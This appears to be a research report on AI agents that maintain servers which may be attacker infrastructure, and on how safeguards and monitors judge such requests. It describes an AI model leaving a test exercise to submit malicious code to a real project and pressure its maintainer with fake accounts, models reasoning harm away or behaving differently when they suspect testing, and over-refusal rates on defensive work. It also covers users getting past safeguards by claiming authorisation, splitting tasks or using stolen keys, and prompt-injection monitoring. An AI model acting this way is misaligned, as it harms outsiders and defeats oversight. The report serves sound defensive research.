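| Denial-of-service tool (Cisco Talos) | Operator's own | Growing number of connected televisions | That they were virtual test machines | Logs left exposed |
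| Russian espionage (Anthropic) | Both | Malware, phishing sites and control channels | None reported | Anthropic's investigation |
| Card shop (Anthropic) | Both | Stolen card records | None reported | Anthropic's investigation |
| Search engine for leaked records (Anthropic) | Both | Stolen personal records | None reported | Anthropic's investigation |
| Phone surveillance in Mali (Anthropic) | A client's | Interception software and the removal of a warrant check | None reported | Anthropic's investigation |
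| Espionage disclosed in November 2025 | Victims' | Break-ins in progress | To work for a security firm | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Fourteen companies (OALABS) | Victims' | Break-ins in progress | To be doing authorised testing | The owner of the server the attacker was using |

All the users in the table dealt with a model or coding agent directly. None of the published cases involves a provider that sold security work to an attacker, so these cases are only indirect evidence about what would happen to such a provider.

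### The false claim of authorised testing

Attackers claim to be security testers because real testers make the same requests. In Trend Micro's case, the attacker wrote the claim into the standing instructions, so every new session began with it. Cisco Talos describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who did the same. The two descriptions are so similar that they may concern one person, so adding up the cases in different companies' reports could count the same attacker twice. Google has also seen attackers pose as students and researchers.

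Talos found that users could often get past a model's safeguards simply by saying that they owned the equipment. Users were sometimes asked for proof, such as a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement on what they could test, but some got further by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

The same logs include people who were probably telling the truth. One had recorded which of a client's systems could and could not be tested, and had prepared more than 40 findings for submission. Talos could not decide about another, who had tested Brazilian shops and health-care sites. Some of their files suggested genuine consultancy work, but the person had also tried a list of common passwords against a site. A model that sees only one request is unlikely to resolve cases that researchers with the complete logs could not, so developers have turned to verifying customers outside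 the conversation.

Requiring proof of ownership would have done little to stop bandcampro, who had rented the new server and could have shown the invoice. But the attacker could not have shown that the dental clinic agreed to have its computers controlled from that server. When an agent finds that a customer's server sends commands to other machines, the provider should therefore ask who owns those machines and whether the owners consented. An honest IT contractor may also control hundreds of computers from one server, but can name the clients and produce their contracts.

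TechRadar reports that the attacker in the OALABS case ran the agents on a third party's server, so checking who owned the server would have been more useful there.

### Stolen accounts and divided work

Knowing who holds an account does not help if someone else is using it. The group behind the card shop stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations and develop the shop. The political activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. In both cases Anthropic's records would have pointed to an innocent customer.

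A provider that traces a suspicious job to a respectable company should therefore consider whether the company's key was stolen before accusing it. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys every seven days. Doing so here would have cut the three weeks to one at most, unless the attackers had also stolen the new key.

Attackers also hide an end use by dividing the work. An Iranian operator built phishing pages and spyware by splitting the work into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic's safeguards worked less well on these tasks than on openly malicious requests. In another case, a Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps, where at least 25,000 users talked to them. The instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the company was charging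 users who thought they were talking to humans.

One of Anthropic's cases involves export diversion. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a distributor in China. The manager said they were for civilian biomedical work, and the emails to suppliers obscured who the real users would be. Each request looked mundane, but the manager also had Claude write briefings to the bureau's director that described the plan as a way around European trade controls.

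A supplier would have received only the email. Anthropic could also read the briefings, so it had better evidence of the end use than a supplier would have had. A security provider could gain the same advantage by comparing a customer's jobs over several months, if it had kept the records and told customers that it would.

### Which cases come to light

Many of the recovered logs became public because attackers left their own servers exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in the Talos study had put their files online by accident. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) describes seven more exposed servers, used by affiliates of two ransomware groups. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) covers another, which held a control program, stolen data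 and the notes the agent read at the start of each session.

Relying on logs left open to the internet creates a serious bias, because an attacker whose agent had properly secured the server would be less likely to expose them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers have an agent harden their servers and 1,000 do not. If researchers find the logs of 0.5% of the first group and 5% of the second, they will have five sets of logs with hardening and 50 without. Hardening would appear in about 9% of the known cases, although half of the attackers had asked for it.

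The lack of hardening in the published cases is therefore weak evidence that it is rare. It may still be rare, because some attackers, like most of MaxiDed's customers, replace their servers instead of protecting them. Bandcampro's whole system fitted into three text files of about five kilobytes, and an agent could use them to rebuild it on a new machine within minutes. The Russian espionage group also used disposable servers. Rebuilding systems is probably the most valuable service an agent can provide to attackers like these.

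A provider could watch for customers who repeatedly order the same unusual setup on new servers, particularly if their old servers disappear after abuse complaints. Web agencies also build many servers from one template, but they usually keep the old ones running.

Developers' reports do not depend on attackers being careless, but they have other gaps. Anthropic cannot see work done with another company's model or with an open-weight model on a private computer. Its monitoring is also more likely to detect stolen passwords than a routine software update. Anthropic says that the cases it published "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. Trend Micro and Cisco sell security products, so they too have reasons to publish striking cases rather than ones in which an agent only kept a server up to date.

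Nobody has published a count of the jobs that agents do on attackers' own systems, or of all maintenance jobs, so the rate can't be calculated. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group thinks it is safe to assume that all attackers now use AI in some way, but those uses could range from translating an email to running a botnet.

A developer could produce a better figure from its own records. In its work on biological misuse, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. A similar review of sessions in which Claude administered a server controlling other machines would give a first estimate of how many belonged to attackers and how many to IT contractors.

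## Measured errors of safeguards that judge security requests

The recovered logs contain refusals and mistakes, but they aren't enough to measure how often a safeguard misjudges a request. That takes a large set of requests for which researchers already know the right answer. Researchers have built several such test sets for security work, but none was designed for the rented server.

### How a screening classifier decides

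A screening classifier is a smaller AI system that reads the traffic between a user and the main model and estimates the probability that it is harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks traffic that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. The numbers below are for an invented example of 10,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful.

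| Threshold (score out of 100) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 90 | 400 |
| 20 | 99 | 2,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 blocks about 18 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Lowering it from 50 to 20 blocks about 178 more for each. A developer might still choose 20 if a single missed harmful request could lead to a disaster.

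A classifier that scores only the request cannot separate the attacker with the rented server from the dentist at any threshold, because their requests get the same score.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026, with stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier release. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier usually reaches harmless material.

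In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. Prohibited uses include command-and-control servers and bulletproof hosting. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits, and low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems. Patching, firewall configuration and general administration are benign, so Anthropic considers any block on them a likely false positive.

Hardening the rented server belongs in both the first category and the last. The classifier's choice would depend on whether it detected the control software. Anthropic says the classifiers look for harmful requests and harmful model outputs, so it is unclear whether a control program's name in a list of running programs would trigger a classifier.

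Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This makes a false positive less harmful to an honest administrator, since Opus 4.8 can install a patch too. It also makes a correct block less useful, because an attacker may get the same patch from Opus 4.8 unless that model refuses.

Anthropic has published few numbers about the classifiers' errors. The figure for sessions comes from Anthropic's early data, as reported by the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions.

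| What Anthropic reported about Fable 5 | Rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on a bypass technique found by Amazon researchers | Over 99% | Uses of that technique, after an update |
| Sessions in which a classifier passed a request to Opus 4.8 | Fewer than 5% on average | All sessions, harmful or not |
| Blocks on low-risk dual-use requests | "A large fraction" | No test set or number |
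| Blocks on benign coding and debugging after the update | More than before | No test set or number |

None of these figures is a false positive rate. The 5% includes correct blocks, and most of the sessions probably had nothing to do with security. A firm that works on vulnerabilities all day could have far more than 5% of its sessions interrupted.

Complaints began almost immediately. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a session blocked after the user typed only "hello!" and a bug report about a refusal to edit an application security architect's résumé. Developers also reported blocks on ordinary system configuration, which is closer to security hardening. These reports show that the classifier made some absurd mistakes, but nobody counted the harmless requests that went through.

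The Amazon report led to the export order that took both models offline in June. According to Anthropic, the technique got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could also write that demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained the stricter classifier, and the models returned on 1 July after almost three weeks offline.

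One false negative, which Anthropic says gave attackers nothing new, harmed the company far more than thousands of false positives had. Other developers will have noticed, so a security provider that builds on their models should expect those models to err towards blocking, and should have a second model ready for routine work.

Some of this has since eased. Vetted defenders can now apply for relaxed safeguards through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later change that greatly reduced the number of benign biology requests blocked. Biology has its own classifier, so this change is only weak evidence of how Anthropic might treat the security classifier.

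Third-party measurements go out of date quickly. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 for comparison, on harmless multiple-choice exam questions. It warned that its results were a snapshot because Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* makes the same point about capability scores.

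### Defensive work that models refused

The most relevant false positive rates come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the competition. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. Across three models the refusal rate was 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

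The models refused 43.8% of hardening requests, the highest rate of any task, followed by 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. They refused no requests to analyse logs.

The 43.8% comes from three models that date from 2024, so it should not be read as a current figure. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague or generic answers as refusals and found them by searching for typical phrases. The test contained no harmful requests, so a model that agreed to everything would have got a perfect score.

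The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of requests that didn't. When requests that mentioned authorisation also contained words like "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate reached 50%. The two groups of requests may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also reworded refused requests to leave out the claim. Refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, since a model sometimes answers a request on the second attempt after refusing it on the first.

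In the logs that Cisco Talos studied, by contrast, users often got past safeguards by saying they owned the equipment. A model cannot check such a claim, and different models seem to react to it in opposite ways. A provider that has verified a customer's authority would do better to record that authority in its own systems than rely on a sentence in the agent's instructions.

Refusals are also harder to handle when an agent works alone. A student can rephrase a refused question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the job as finished. Since 11 June, Fable 5 has returned a machine-readable code when it blocks a request sent by software, so a provider can at least detect an unfinished patch and send someone to complete it.

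In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose ignoring what users say about their intentions and judging the technical content of a request on five dimensions: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. This would probably prevent many of the refusals in the student competition. It would also approve every request to install updates on the rented server, because installing updates helps defenders, contributes nothing directly to an attack and is among administrators' most common requests.

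### Comparing a request with the agent's purpose

Copty and colleagues built "intent profiles" that give a safeguard more context. Each profile describes an agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use, the data it may touch and what it must refuse. An AI model compiles the profile from the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, the organisation's policies take priority over the role, and the role over the configuration.

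The safeguard then gives each request one of four labels:

- Benign requests fit the agent's purpose.
- Out-of-scope requests are innocent but meant for some other agent, such as a tax question put to a travel-booking agent.
- Abusive requests deliberately try to turn the agent to another use, without attacking anything.
- Malicious requests have an explicit attack as their aim.

For the first experiment, the researchers generated 1,000 test requests and kept the 887 that passed their checks. They reviewed 100 of these by hand and agreed with 98 of the labels. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then labelled all 887 with three different amounts of context. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a label is right when the model uses it with the share of true cases it finds.

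| Context besides the conversation | Average | Malicious | Abusive | Out of scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| Original policies and configuration | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| Intent profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

All the information in the profile was already in the policies and configuration, so the 34-point gain comes from organising it. Some of the gain may be due to the test's design, because the test labels requests by whether they fit the profile. Most of the gain was on out-of-scope requests, which the model usually labelled benign without the profile.

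The second experiment used AgentDojo, a test developed by others, in which text planted in emails and other documents is meant to hijack an agent. The monitor read the records of 10,536 completed runs to identify the successful attacks, of which there were 2,480. With the profile, it scored a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen other run 94.9% of the time. The figure was 90.9% for an existing monitor called AlignmentCheck and 84.3% for a monitor with no information about the agent.

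At the fixed threshold the researchers chose, however, AlignmentCheck raised far fewer false alarms. About 96% of its flags were right, compared with 76% for the profile-based monitor, which caught slightly more attacks (93% against 91%). Those figures imply false positive rates of roughly 1% for AlignmentCheck and 9% for the profile-based monitor. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of AlignmentCheck's flags would be right, and about 1% of the profile-based monitor's. A higher threshold would help the profile-based monitor, which the researchers' curves show doing particularly well when false positives must be rare. But nearly all the harmless runs in this test were failed attacks, and only 97 were ordinary work.

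The third experiment used the profile to change what the agent received. One method removed or rewrote unsuitable parts of a request before the agent saw it. The agent then responded correctly 85% of the time, meaning that it completed a benign request or fully refused any other. The figure was 78% with an existing filter and 69% with no protection. A second method rewrote the agent's standing instructions and reached 83%, against 80% and 81% for two existing techniques. The agent completed 97% of benign requests without protection, but only 91% with the first method and 94% with the second. One model simulated the agent's replies and another graded them, and the grades matched those of human reviewers in 95 of 100 cases.

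All three experiments test judgments of whether a request fits the agent's purpose, not what the customer's system is for. The method also assumes that the policies behind the profile are genuine, but an attacker who runs their own agent writes those policies. The agent that moved the clinic botnet's control server, for example, was doing what its operator had deployed it to do.

A provider that runs the agent itself could add a rule to the profile forbidding the agent to maintain software that controls other people's machines without their consent. If the agent then came across such software, the job would become out of scope, and the profile helped most with out-of-scope requests. Copty and colleagues did not test such a rule.

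### Harm spread over many steps

Attackers can also divide a harmful job into requests that each look harmless, as the Iranian operator in Anthropic's report did. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that leading agents refuse harmful tasks much less often when the tasks arrive in pieces.

A monitor that follows the whole conversation can catch many of these. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitoring set-ups on 582 divided-up harmful jobs and 583 harmless ones of the same form. When allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless jobs, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones. The monitor that caught 78% saw only the agent's latest message, and giving it the full history raised its catch rate to 94%. This is a good argument for letting a security agent's monitor see earlier visits.

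The monitors were much worse at timing. In one test conversation, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful decision and the completion of the attack, which in this conversation means from message 25 to message 68. The best monitor flagged half the harmful jobs in time, and the worst flagged 14%. These results overstate the monitors' performance because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the test data. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered the timing scores by about 12 points on average.

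Most of the badly timed flags came too early, during preparation. This timing matters less for a security provider if an early flag leads only to a question. The 10% limit on false flags is a bigger problem, because a provider with 100,000 jobs would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

The monitors also had trouble recognising when an agent had behaved well. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A single AI model wrote all the conversations and tool results, so the rates could be quite different on real systems.

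Unlike the pieces in these tests, which add up to something harmful, the steps of a hardening job produce a well-maintained server. A monitor could therefore check every request and agent action and still detect nothing wrong, unless it also checked what the server was doing to other computers.

### Recognising harm and carrying on

Even if the agent works out what the server is for, it may finish the job anyway, judging by a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had set Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual security safeguards off. Mythos 5 left the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s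 incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations.

The full analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the moment just before the malicious code went in, this time with simulated tools. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

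After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When left to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. For some of them, this gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

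The models' written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also explained evidence away, taking a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. An agent trying to finish a hardening job might likewise decide that several hundred connected machines must belong to the customer.

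Telling the model not to attack worked much better than giving it evidence. When the researchers added a section with this instruction to the summary, the model attacked in three of 25 samples. The sample is small and the result is still alarming, but it suggests that a provider should give its agent an explicit rule about when to stop, rather than trust it to work this out from the evidence. It would be safer still to have separate software make the decision. The software could interrupt the job at fixed points, ask a fresh copy of the model what the machine appears to be for, and withdraw the agent's login if the answer is bad enough.

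Newer models may need this less. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three later Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. But those later models suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or were being careful because they suspected a test.

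All these models were attacking someone, which is more obviously wrong than updating a web server. Models that recognise harm could be less likely to stop in hardening jobs, where no single step looks bad, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### A test for hardening jobs

No public test appears to measure whether an agent notices attack infrastructure while hardening it. Campbell and colleagues measured refusals of hardening requests, but only from honest users. The tests with harmful users cover agents that carry out attacks or follow planted instructions.

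A suitable test would use pairs of servers with the same version of Linux, outdated web software and weak logins, and would give the agent the same request for each server. In each pair, one server would send an attacker's commands to 300 compromised machines, and the other would belong to an IT contractor who manages 300 machines with their owners' consent. An agent that flagged both would be reacting to something they share, so the testers should count the pairs in which it stops work only on the attacker's server.

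The test would also need the other lookalikes that providers meet, each with a right response agreed beforehand.

| Test server | What looks suspicious | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's control server | Commands to hundreds of machines | Stop and refer the job to a person |
| Contractor's management server | Commands to hundreds of machines | Ask who owns the machines, then finish |
| Hacked online shop | Control software the owner did not install | Warn the owner through recorded contact details |
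| Malware laboratory | Malicious programs contacting control servers | Ask for evidence of the research, then finish |
| Red team's server | Attack tools | Confirm the work with the client, then finish |
| Dentist's booking site | Nothing | Finish without questions |

The testers should report the false positive rate for each kind of honest customer separately. If laboratories and red teams made up 1% of the honest customers, an agent could refuse all of them and still have an overall false positive rate of 1%.

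The testers would need about 3,000 honest servers, with none wrongly flagged, to show with reasonable confidence that an agent wrongly flags fewer than one honest customer in 1,000. About 200 attack servers would be enough to measure a catch rate near 95% to within three percentage points. Testers can create virtual servers automatically, so this is affordable for a model developer or a government institute.

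After measuring both error rates, the testers could calculate what share of flags would be correct at several base rates, such as one attacker in ten customers and one in 1,000. They would not need to include 999 honest servers for every attacker unless the test involved human reviewers, who may stop taking flags seriously when most are wrong.

After each job, the testers should ask the agent in a separate session what the machine was for, as AISI did with the maintainer. If the agent answers incorrectly, it needs better access or better training in recognising the signs. If it answers correctly but still hardened the attacker's server, the provider needs a way to stop it from doing such work.

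The servers should be real virtual machines on an isolated network. In AISI's 100 exercises, another AI model simulated the surroundings, and GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may not act to protect anyone. Some servers should host an innocent website on the first visit and control software on the second. Some customers should answer the agent's questions truthfully and others should lie. The testers should keep part of the collection private so that developers can't train their models on it and attackers can't learn which signs to remove.
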